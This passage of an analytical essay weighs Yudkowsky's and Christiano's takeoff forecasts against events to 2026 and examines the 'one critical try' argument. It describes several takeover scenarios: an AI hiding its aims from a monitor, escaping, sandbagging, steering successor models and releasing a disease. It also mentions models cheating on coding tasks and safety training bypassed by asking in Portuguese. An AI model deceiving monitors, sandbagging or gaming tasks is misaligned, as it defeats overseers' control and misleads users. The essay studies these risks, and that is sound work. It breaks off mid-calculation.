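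These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results. Most people will never prove a new theorem, however long they try. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable even without intelligence needing* (Towards Keeperhood, 2024) argues that Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more, without his brain needing three times as much training as theirs. On this view, AI progress could look slow through most of the human range and then produce a burst of discoveries near the top. The recent mathematics fits this view, but larger training budgets and better methods could also have produced it.

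### When the crossing began, and in what

Yudkowsky's defence depends partly on when AI reached the level of the village idiot. The table shows the time from each of four possible dates to October 2026, on the assumption that AI has not yet reached Einstein's level in general.

| First model at the village-idiot level | Time since then | Share of 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | 6 years 4 months | 8.4% |
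| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3 years 7 months | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 years 5 months | 3.2% |
| o1 (September 2024) | 2 years 1 month | 2.8% |

Every period in the table is a small share of the history of AI but longer than a hundred weeks. The old claim was therefore nearly right if it meant "soon, compared with 75 years", and badly wrong if it meant "weeks or hours". Someone who counts from o1 and accepts Astra's mathematics as Einstein's level gets a crossing of two years. That matches the two-year FOOM that Yudkowsky allowed for in 2008, but he had a single project in mind, and several companies made this crossing at about the same time.

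The dates in the table also depend on the assumption that an AI has a single level of ability. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the habit of placing AI and people on a single scale. It discusses Ray Kurzweil's description of narrow AI, which performs a specific function at or above the human level. People still place such a system below themselves because it can do only a few things and they can do many. Language models can do many things too, but some participants in Shlegeris's discussion thought the models were still below the village idiot in important ways and already beyond Einstein in others.

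"Village idiot" is also a vague standard. In *seq rerun my childhood role model*, one reader took it to mean someone known locally as a simpleton, not a person with a severe mental disability. Such a person can usually learn a simple job, remember last week's instructions and notice when something has gone wrong. In 2025 a participant in the other discussion doubted that AI could yet replace even the worst professionals in many occupations without supervision, though it was better than them at most of the individual tasks. The participant thought therapy and tutoring might be exceptions.

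If AI has not fully reached the level of the village idiot, it hasn't started crossing the human range, and the chart could still be right. One commenter expects this because language models may work too differently from people to count as AGI. Yudkowsky did not use this defense, since he conceded the point about apparent levels. Anyone who does use it should say in advance which of a village idiot's abilities an AI must have before the crossing counts as started. Otherwise, they can dismiss each new model that stays near the human level as not yet having reached it.

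## How long takeover takes in the scenarios of 2008 and of the 2020s

AI has now spent years near the human level, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of "weeks or hours". But how fast AI improves is a separate question from how fast it could take control. An AI that took ten years to surpass people might then defeat them in an afternoon. If it surpassed them in an afternoon, it might still need ten years to build the robots and power stations required to survive without them.

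When people call a takeover "fast", they may have any of three clocks in mind.

- The takeoff clock runs from roughly human-level ability to far superhuman ability.
- The takeover clock runs from the AI's first hostile step, such as secretly copying itself to outside computers, to the point where nobody can stop it.
- The warning clock runs from the first sign of danger that people could see to the end.

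Few scenarios give a figure for all three.

| Scenario | Takeoff clock | Takeover clock | Warning clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks or hours expected, two years allowed | About a week to nanotechnology | Not stated |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Minutes to days, months to years, or decades and longer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gwern's short story, 2022 | Days, no exact total | Days, no exact total | Not stated |
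| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Not stated; ends after people have lost control | More than a month, no total | Not stated |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 (the ending in which everyone dies) | About nine months | Under three years | Under three years |
| Its authors' revisions to 2026 | A range, no single figure | Not restated | Not restated |

### Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014

In a 2008 book chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that orders custom proteins to start building molecular machines. He guessed that this might take about a week from the moment the AI could work out how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins accurately in 2020, but no such machines followed. This does not refute his guess, because the AI he imagined could also design new machines and had a reason to build them. But it shows that one ability in the story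 can arrive years before the others.

Bostrom left the length of the takeoff open. He called it fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. In his formula,

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, including the AI's own. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A takeoff is therefore fast if the effort rises steeply while the difficulty stays low.

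Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until they had lost. A moderate one would give them time to react but little time to work out how. Only a slow one would allow time for new institutions and trial and error. If GPT-4 counts as roughly human-level, the takeoff has already lasted more than three years, which rules out his fast category. If no AI has yet reached that level in general, the takeoff has not begun and all three categories remain possible.

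In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the length of the takeoff as partly a matter of choice. He concludes that, under many assumptions, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. That advice makes sense only if developers can stop between AGI and superintelligence, which a takeoff of minutes or hours would hardly allow. But the paper does not retract his view that a fast takeoff could happen.

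### Three stories about trained networks

In Gwern's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, takeover is nearly as fast as in the 2008 scenarios. He set out to write a sudden takeoff using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger. A researcher runs an automated search for better learning methods, and the model it produces escapes, spreads across the Internet and defeats humanity within days. The model gains power mainly by taking over other people's computers, whereas a seed AI would have rewritten its own code. The story shows that a FOOM scenario can be written about trained networks, but it isn't evidence of how likely that scenario is.

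Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company builds an AI called Sable, which becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips. During a 16-hour test on hard mathematics problems, Sable decides to escape and hides this from a smaller AI that monitors it. It also arranges for the version the company sells to have the same aim. Some copies escape, collect money and recruit human helpers.

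Sable then releases a disease that causes cancer about a month after a mild infection. People desperate for treatments give AIs more computers and control of more of the economy. Sable still does not make itself vastly smarter, because it is not sure that a smarter version would share its goals. Once it solves that problem, it becomes superintelligent and humanity dies.

Collier's review called the intelligence explosion essential to everything that follows in the book, and complained that the book gives it only two sentences. Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that cannot improve itself much until people have lost control, to show that their core argument does not need a rapid explosion. So the book de-emphasises the fast takeoff but does not retract it, and Harms, who works at MIRI, adds that Yudkowsky still considers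 a rapid explosion at least somewhat likely.

Harms is right that the plot works without an AI that redesigns itself, but it still depends on a sudden gain in ability. The new method of using extra chips makes Sable far more capable almost overnight. Yudkowsky and Soares have removed most of the self-improvement from their story, but much less of the suddenness. If several companies had reached the same ability over a few years, their staff would probably have dealt with weaker versions of Sable first.

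*AI 2027* comes from later authors, so it offers a comparison with the original proponents' scenarios rather than a revision of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In their story, a fictional American company automates programming in March 2027 and has a superintelligence by December. By September, its best model is secretly working against the company and plans to make the next model loyal to itself. The company's researchers find evidence of this, and their warning reaches the press in October.

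The story then splits into two endings, depending on how people respond to a warning. In one, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AIs spend more than two years winning people's trust and building a robot economy, then kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the other, the company slows down, replaces the model with a more transparent one and keeps control.

The authors have since published a new model, in late 2025, that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), partly because the tasks that AI could complete were growing faster than they had assumed. These revisions mainly concern when takeoff would start, and much less how long an AI would need to take over or how much warning people would get.

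### Why a slow takeoff could still end quickly

The length of a takeover is measured from when the AI acts, so it can be short even if the AI took years to become capable. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange about takeoff speed, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to grow at its normal rate until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds cover only the final attack, since an AI would presumably need longer to prepare it.

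Yudkowsky argued that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would not act against them, because the other 5% could get it caught. Once it was very certain that it could hide everything, it would have a reason to attack. People would then see a harmless AI become hostile after its ability to hide had risen by only a few percentage points.

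*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI that has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. Its best plan is to lie low for a year, and perhaps to pretend to be less intelligent than it is. Anyone who judged progress by the AI's actions would see little happen in the year before the disaster.

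Christiano replied that if an AI can take off in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done it in a month, and that earlier AI would have been the one to try. On this view, a slower takeoff tends to make takeover slower too, because the first AI able to win will only be able to win slowly.

The disagreement is about whether the weaker AI would try. Harms suggests that an AI that clearly cannot take over might avoid thinking about it, since such thoughts would not help it achieve its goals. The first AI to put serious effort into scheming might then be the first one that could succeed. He calls this a hard question and has heard people argue both sides. Some current models write out deceptive plans where people can read them, so weak AIs do not always wait until they can hide their plans. But a model that deceives a user in a short test is very different from one that patiently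 plans a takeover, and we may learn little about the second from the failures of the first.

An AI that waits also runs risks. Its developers may replace it with a new model that has different goals, as AI companies now do every few months. That is why both Sable and the AI in *AI 2027* try to influence their successors. A rival company may build something stronger. And the longer the AI waits, the more chances people have to discover its plans.

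These figures are illustrative. Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of discovering the plan. If that chance stays the same, the probability that they discover it within *n* months is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column assumes that the AI gets better at hiding, so the monthly chance halves every six months.

| Time the AI waits | Discovered, constant 5% a month | Discovered, chance halves every six months |
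|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 46% | 37% |
| Three years | 84% | 45% |

Waiting years is far more dangerous for the AI than waiting days. But if its ability to hide outpaces people's ability to detect it, most of the danger comes early, and an AI that gets through the first year takes on little extra risk by waiting longer. Better monitoring therefore matters most while AIs are still bad at hiding.

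People also have to act on what they discover. In *AI 2027* they have more than two years after the warning, and in one ending they waste that time. Collier cites the scenario as one where people get plenty of chances to catch the AIs. Harms answers that a chance to notice helps little if nobody stops the work in time. He thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

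Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) notes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in the book that there might be no "warning shot" before superintelligence. Their view is compatible with Harms's trickle of ambiguous signs, but it makes the warning clock hard to use, because someone looking back may date the first warning years before the end even though people living through those years disagreed about whether there had been one.

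### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected to see first

Christiano became the main defender of a gradual takeoff after he published an essay on the subject in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

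His main reason was that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI should exist first, and people would already be using that version to make money and improve AI. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be an earlier version but thought it would have much less effect, and he gave three examples. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced almost no power. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, by his estimate, but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

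Christiano thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was a poor guide to AI progress. He argued that natural selection did not favour animals for their ability to do science, so a small change could produce a huge gain in it by accident. AI developers look for usefulness directly and should find such changes early, while their AIs are still weak. Yudkowsky answered that such a jump is still possible, because a modest change to a brain opened up many fields at once, whatever natural selection was favouring. Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect fewer accidental jumps, but it cannot establish that developers have already found every such change.

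Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how quickly AI would get better at AI research. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He thought it might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He estimated that around the time AI matched people, it would take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. Yudkowsky thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

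Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble turning their disagreement into predictions about the near future. In a further conversation in November 2021 (recorded in Christiano and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from far fewer frames of play than earlier programs. He thought it might flatly contradict Christiano's view. An outside estimate put the improvement at about fourfold over a version of DeepMind's MuZero. Christiano guessed that the field had already improved fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain did not surprise him much. He added that few people had worked on the problem and that nobody stood to make much money from it.

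Christiano's most important assumption was that the research leading to transformative AI would take place in a crowded field, with far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. A major application that came from a clever idea in a neglected field would seriously challenge his view. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might well be a strange prototype from outside the crowded field, just as the Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny share of all spending on transport. He could also imagine it coming from within the crowded field, but thought that somewhat less likely.

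### How those expectations stand in 2026

Christiano was right about where the strongest systems would come from. They are large models of the kind all the leading companies build, in probably the most crowded field in technology. He also expected investment to rise rapidly. When he described a world with trillions of dollars of AI spending and revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning that much.

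The world has moved a long way towards Christiano's description without reaching it. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a 77% increase in the companies' capital spending in one year. That growth is fast, but far smaller than the tenfold jump in total research spending, from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, that Christiano had said would make his view more like Yudkowsky's.

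Coding assistants improved much as Christiano expected, but their revenue grew faster than he predicted. In 2021 he guessed that OpenAI's Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give less than $160 million by 2025. In late 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. Yudkowsky would not make a forecast for Codex, but said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex.

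Nvidia's success is clearer evidence against Christiano's view. He expected competitors to reduce the large markup on its chips, and the company to fall behind other firms that benefited from AI. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, but remarked that such a lead did not fit Christiano's picture of competition very well. Nvidia has done well since, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). A firm can evidently stay ahead for years in a market where hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake, so heavy investment alone does not guarantee short leads.

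Christiano predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said, tentatively, that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work. If the figures are roughly right, partial automation has come before any catastrophe, as Christiano expected, but Claude's share rose very quickly.

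Yudkowsky also doubted that regulators would let AI products reach the market in time to matter. His example was a company that could build a true self-driving car but would get permission to sell it only after the world had ended. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably be common by then. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which is some evidence for Christiano's view, though few people own a car that can drive itself everywhere.

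World output is still growing at about its old rate. Christiano's four-year doubling has not begun, but he expected it only when AI was much more powerful. Yudkowsky expected normal growth until the takeover. Normal growth today is therefore weak evidence about which of them is right.

Overall, the run-up so far looks more like the world Christiano described. It is harder to say how much this counts against Yudkowsky, because his view allowed for many kinds of run-up. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that someone who makes so few predictions should not claim that events have proved him right. That objection seems fair. Yudkowsky's lack of predictions about the run-up also explains why gradual progress since 2021 has not done more to weaken his forecast of a sudden end.

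### The one bet

The only clear-cut disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in early 2022. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google's result, and Christiano accepted that the answer was yes.

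Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That was close to the change the bet alone would justify, because Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, and doubling the odds of a view held at 30% raises its probability to about 46%. But Christiano also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. By 2025 the leading companies were working hard on mathematics, so the medal came from the kind of field in which he expected steady progress.

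Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. Willison (2025), in a blog post about Google's announcement, noted that the systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem.

In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was: programmers of roughly average ability earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ended. None has happened. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and thought that people would have to face the danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was willing to bet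 on rapid economic growth, but could not find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect any winnings much before the end of the world.

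## What was kept, and whether the conclusion still follows

Yudkowsky has given up or weakened much of his old account of how AI would become superintelligent, but he still expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. These positions can be consistent, because his reasons are mostly claims about what a superintelligence would want and could do, and they apply whether someone wrote its program by hand or trained it.

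### The claims that did not change

Yudkowsky made five claims before deep learning succeeded and has made them again since.

1. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In his 2008 book chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky argued that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so people should not expect an AI to share their motives. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed it among the basics he assumed his readers already knew.
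2. Most goals favour gaining power and resisting shutdown, because an AI can do more towards nearly any goal if it has more resources and nobody turns it off. Collier quotes the best-known early version, which also appears in the 2008 chapter: the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would also see people as a threat, since they might switch it off.
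3. A superintelligence could win a decisive advantage through new technology. In 2008 Yudkowsky's example was molecular machines built from custom proteins. In 2025, as Kraus quotes, he and Soares compared humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".
4. People cannot repeat the first critical attempt. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to stay fixed forever once it could modify itself reliably. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because failure would leave nobody to try again.
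5. The default result is extinction. Collier finds this conclusion in Yudkowsky's writing from 2005 to 2008. In the 2025 book, he and Soares put it as "If anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, everyone everywhere dies".

Yudkowsky has changed his reasons for some of these claims. He now mainly argues that failure would be permanent because people could not correct or switch off an AI that had already defeated them. This would be true even if the AI never modified itself.

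Yudkowsky also expects a different kind of bad goal. In the late 2000s he argued that human values are fragile, so an AI that had learned nearly all of them but not, say, the value of novelty could still ruin the future. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms reports a recent conversation in which Yudkowsky said that the book puts little weight on this argument because present methods are too crude to get that close. He now expects training to get parts of the goal roughly right in familiar situations, but an AI that pursued those parts as far as it could in unfamiliar situations would produce results very different from what its developers wanted.

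The first two claims are easier to defend than the fifth because they are more limited. If intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can be combined with a kind one. To conclude that AI will cause extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that developers will fail to give an AI the right goal, and that they won't discover the failure in time to correct it. The second step might depend on the speed of takeoff.

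### Whether the book needs a fast takeoff

In September 2025, Collier started a dispute by complaining that the book relies on a fast takeoff without defending it. She allowed that Yudkowsky and Soares might reasonably not want to debate their critics in a popular book. But in *Resources for Introduction*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that they meant the book "to cover the entire core argument". So they either think the argument works without a fast takeoff or left out a necessary part of it.

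Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on it. Harms tried to check this using a list of the book's main points that the forecaster Peter Wildeford had written for his own review.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will eventually build it.
2. AI minds are alien, and people do not understand them well enough to give them reliable values.
3. Training an AI to be nice does not make it nice.
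4. Nearly any AI will want power.
5. People get only one chance to specify its values correctly.
6. Superintelligence will therefore almost certainly lead to extinction.
7. Governments should halt large-scale AI development worldwide.
8. At the very least, they should prepare to be able to halt it later.

Harms concluded that none of these points depends on FOOM. He is clearly right about the first four, whose truth would not change if AI took fifty years to go from human level to superintelligence. He noted one possible exception, that people might learn to align AI during a slow takeoff, so their present ignorance would matter less. He also pointed out that FOOM does not have to produce a single AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to attack, and they say in the supplement that whether one AI would dominate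 is a hard question.

Harms's check is less convincing for the sixth point. Even if the first five are all true, it does not follow that extinction is nearly certain. Having only one chance at something difficult is a reason to fear failure, but people sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time.

Both sides also used "fast takeoff" for two different things. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an earlier LessWrong post, separates progress that jumps from progress that is fast but continuous. Harms makes a similar point with *AI 2027*, which extends existing trends and still ends up with an intelligence explosion. Clara Collier agreed that her wording had been too strong. She first wrote that the book needs an intelligence explosion, then changed this to a fast takeoff, and finally, in the discussion under Harms's post, to "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first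 AGI and earlier systems. The last version is her best, because a smooth takeoff that lasted only a year might still give developers a series of slightly weaker AIs to learn from.

### The one-chance argument

The argument that people have only one chance takes two premises.

1. Some AI system will be the first that is able to take over the world.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will take over, and people will not be able to reverse the result.

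It follows that people must align the first such system correctly, with no second attempt if they fail. Neither premise is about speed. Failure would be equally permanent whether the system became able to take over after a week of self-improvement or after thirty years of small upgrades.

Harms compares this to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would have a lot of useful knowledge from earlier spacecraft, but a miss would still kill everyone. Having only one chance therefore does not imply that earlier experience is useless. Collier had argued that the book's claim of a single chance rests on the assumption that we can learn nothing from current AIs.

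But the asteroid also shows how little the one-chance argument proves. Let *q* be the probability that people succeed on a given attempt. With one attempt, the probability of disaster is

1 − *q*.

If they could try *n* times, and each attempt was independent, it would be

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 50%, the risk of disaster is 50% with one attempt and 12.5% with three. The one-chance argument establishes that *n*, the number of attempts, is 1. That makes the risk higher, but it does not give a value for *q*. To conclude that disaster is at least 95% likely, someone has to show that *q* is at most 5%.

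Engineers have sometimes done well on a first attempt that they could not fully rehearse. In 1976 NASA's first attempt to land on Mars succeeded, and the lander, Viking 1, worked for more than six years until a faulty command from Earth cut off contact. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, complains in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in spacecraft and nuclear reactors but never mention the many that worked. A fair estimate of *q* would have to count both successes and failures, and account for the fact that an AI, unlike a spacecraft or a reactor, might try to deceive its engineers.

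The argument is too optimistic in one respect. If several companies build systems that can take over, every company has to succeed in aligning its system. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance, the probability that all five succeed is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. This assumes that the first aligned system does not help to stop the others, which it well might.

### Whether there is a first system

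Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, rejects the first premise. In the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he predicts that AIs will take on more and more control of the world through a long series of releases, none of them decisive by itself. He compares this to genetic engineering. If parents could make each generation of children a little smarter and healthier, enhanced people would eventually run most companies and governments, but at no point would anyone create "the superhuman" who took over. In this scenario, AI developers could release imperfect AIs, see what went wrong and fix the next version, as they did after Sydney.

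Another commenter answered that the argument concerns a "sufficiently critical try", an attempt to align an AI so powerful that people would lose control of the world if the attempt failed. Barnett's prediction rules out such a try only if people can contain every failure, however powerful AIs become. Otherwise, the first try whose failure they couldn't contain is the critical one, even if it involves thousands of AIs from several companies and nobody recognises it at the time. A third commenter thought people might pass the point of no return long before any AI openly took over, because the economy would depend too heavily on AI for anyone to stop it.

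These replies preserve the premise but make it much less clear what counts as the first critical attempt. Collier thinks it is a mistake to look for a level of intelligence at which an AI can take over, because its chances also depend on how people and other AIs respond. She expects a wide range of AIs that are better than human experts but can't defeat humanity by themselves. She also doubts that intelligence alone would be enough. The biologists she consulted were all extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many slow, real-world experiments.

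If Collier is right, developers would have some time to study AIs that were dangerous but not yet unbeatable. But she has not shown that they would get a second attempt at aligning an unbeatable one. Harms grants that people could learn from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but says they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

### The missing premise

Yudkowsky and Soares need a third premise to conclude that failure is nearly certain because there is only one chance. The premise is that what people learn from weaker systems will not carry over well enough to the first one able to take over. This almost followed from FOOM, because if an AI went from harmless to unbeatable in a week, developers would have no time to learn from anything in between. Once the argument no longer relies on FOOM, the premise needs another defence, and the sharp left turn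 is one attempt at that.

One comment under Harms's post quotes Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

Harms denies that Yudkowsky holds the second claim in that form. As Harms understands him, Yudkowsky thinks present alignment work is "insufficient", not irrelevant, because the problem is too hard for the time and care that people will give it. This position is more reasonable but harder to support. If nothing carried over from weaker AIs, people would have little hope, but if a lot carries over, someone has to estimate how much, and how much the first critical system requires.

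Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument that too little will carry over, which Kraus quotes, is that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they do not explain why they expect such a clean break, and he suspects they are assuming a sudden jump in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans. He thinks that without this jump, each generation of AI could help people align the next.

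Yudkowsky answered in the comments under Barak's post. He described the gap as the difference between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". He wrote that even if the move from one to the other is continuous, alignment still has to keep working across the gap. He added that he had found no way to say this without some audiences thinking he meant a hard takeoff or a single dominant AI.

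Yudkowsky is right that a gap remains however slowly people cross it. But a difference between two situations does not show that methods that worked in the first will fail in the second. As one reader put it in the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences between the two places don't affect most machines. So Yudkowsky and Soares have to identify a difference that would affect alignment.

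### What could fail without a jump in ability

The most important candidate is that an AI's incentives change once it can win, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that attacks only when it can hide everything. Testing one AI may therefore reveal little about what a slightly more capable one will do.

A commenter under Barak's post described a version of the problem with two thresholds. Suppose AIs above a capability level *X* can reliably hide their bad intentions, and AIs above a higher level *Y* can take over. Developers can catch and study scheming AIs only below *X*, but their methods have to work all the way up to *Y*. The AIs they catch may also be unrepresentative, since they differ from the ones that avoid being caught.

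Suppose that in this example *X* is 60 and *Y* is 100 on some scale of ability. AIs that improve by 10 points a year spend four years in the range where they can hide but not yet win, while AIs that improve by 40 points a year spend one year there. Ability rises steadily through the same 40-point range in both cases, so the premise that lessons will not carry over can be true without any sudden gain in ability.

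Slower progress would still help. Researchers would have four years to get better at detecting deception, for instance by reading a network's internal activity, and each improvement would raise *X*. If they raised it above *Y*, they could still catch every AI able to take over. The same commenter thought researchers probably would be able to study AIs that hide their intentions before it was too late, but that this could easily go badly because the AIs would try to avoid being studied, developers might be in a great hurry, and researchers might have few capable examples to learn from.

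Barak finds the underlying story unlikely. He pictures a sequence of models, each slightly more capable than the last and with more responsibility in the real world. For the danger to stay hidden, one generation would have to want a takeover, recognise that it could not succeed, and wait for a later generation to act. It would also have to hide its aims perfectly while making mistakes in everything else. Barak expects any tendency to scheme to grow or shrink gradually from one model to the next, so developers would see smaller failures first. Someone asked him to suppose that all scheming AIs were perfectly allied, so that an early one would willingly wait for its successors. That would answer part of his objection, but it is a large assumption, and it would not explain how the early AI could hide its aims so reliably.

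Oversight could also fail because an AI's way of thinking gradually changes. Another commenter imagined a humourless supervisor who monitors an earnest AI by reading its thoughts. If the AI learns to be sarcastic, the supervisor will misread it, even though it still thinks in English and may have become only slightly more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in the book, of an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. The alarm may work in both English and Spanish, then fail when the thinker starts to reason about electricity and air pressure.

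These examples show that small changes can break a particular safeguard. But developers who noticed a failure in a weak AI could usually repair it, so if ability grows smoothly, the worry is again about failures that nobody notices. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore doesn't require a discontinuity in ability, but it does require one somewhere. In the example with two thresholds, it comes when an AI gets good enough at hiding its failures that developers no longer see them.

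### How Collier and her critics left it

Collier argued that if Sable, the AI in the book's story, is only a more intense version of existing models, people should be able to use what they have learned from those models to contain it. If Sable is radically different, she said, Yudkowsky and Soares should defend the jump from existing models. She thought they were trying to have it both ways. She also objected to how they describe the contest, in which "deep capabilities" defeat the "shallow tricks" that people use as safeguards. People who call the safeguards shallow will expect them to fail, but the label doesn't show that they will.

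One of her critics replied with evidence that existing safeguards often do not carry over. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. As late as 2024, users could get around some of this training by asking in Portuguese. The critic thought that people surprised this often should expect more surprises, and blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than incompetence.

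Collier answered that companies had fixed most of the failures she knew of, or could have fixed them with a little work. She thought the record gave more reason to worry about laziness and the pursuit of power than about technical difficulty. Another commenter described a failure that was harder to fix. Several models released in 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often cheated on programming tasks. The companies knew this before release but could not fix it in time, even though it hurt their customers. The commenter expected the problem to get better before AIs became superhuman, and was not sure how much people could infer from it about a catastrophic failure.

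This evidence is too mixed to support near-certainty in either direction. Safeguards have failed in new situations often enough that nobody should yet trust them to work on a superintelligence. But developers have fixed many of those failures, sometimes with methods that also worked on the next model.

By the end of the exchange, Collier and Harms were closer than their essays suggest. She said MIRI's case was "maybe plausible" without a radical discontinuity, but she could not see how it was certain. She would also have agreed with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Harms agreed that the book does not establish that everyone would certainly die if people built superintelligence. He added that it is hard to know how good alignment research will be by then, and that as far as he knows, Yudkowsky and Soares both think a wiser civilisation could build superintelligence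 safely.

The conclusion still follows in a weaker form. Building a superintelligence soon would be extremely dangerous if some AI will be able to take over, failure would be permanent, and nobody knows how to make alignment carry over reliably. This argument requires neither a seed AI nor a fast takeoff. Concluding that extinction is nearly certain requires much more confidence that alignment will not carry over. The arguments about incentives and hiding justify that confidence only if hiding works very reliably over a wide range of abilities. A sudden takeoff would make near-certainty easier to justify, because developers would have less time to find and repair failures.

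### Two readings of an unchanged conclusion

Yudkowsky's supporters can say that he kept his conclusion because several independent routes lead to it, which fits Sabien's comparison with Stockfish. Some evidence supports this reading. Most of the kept claims are not about architecture, so the success of neural networks could not refute them.

But even a well-supported conclusion should become a little less likely when one of its supports weakens. Suppose there are two independent routes to disaster, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is

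1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%.

If new evidence lowers the chance of the first route to 20%, the total falls to

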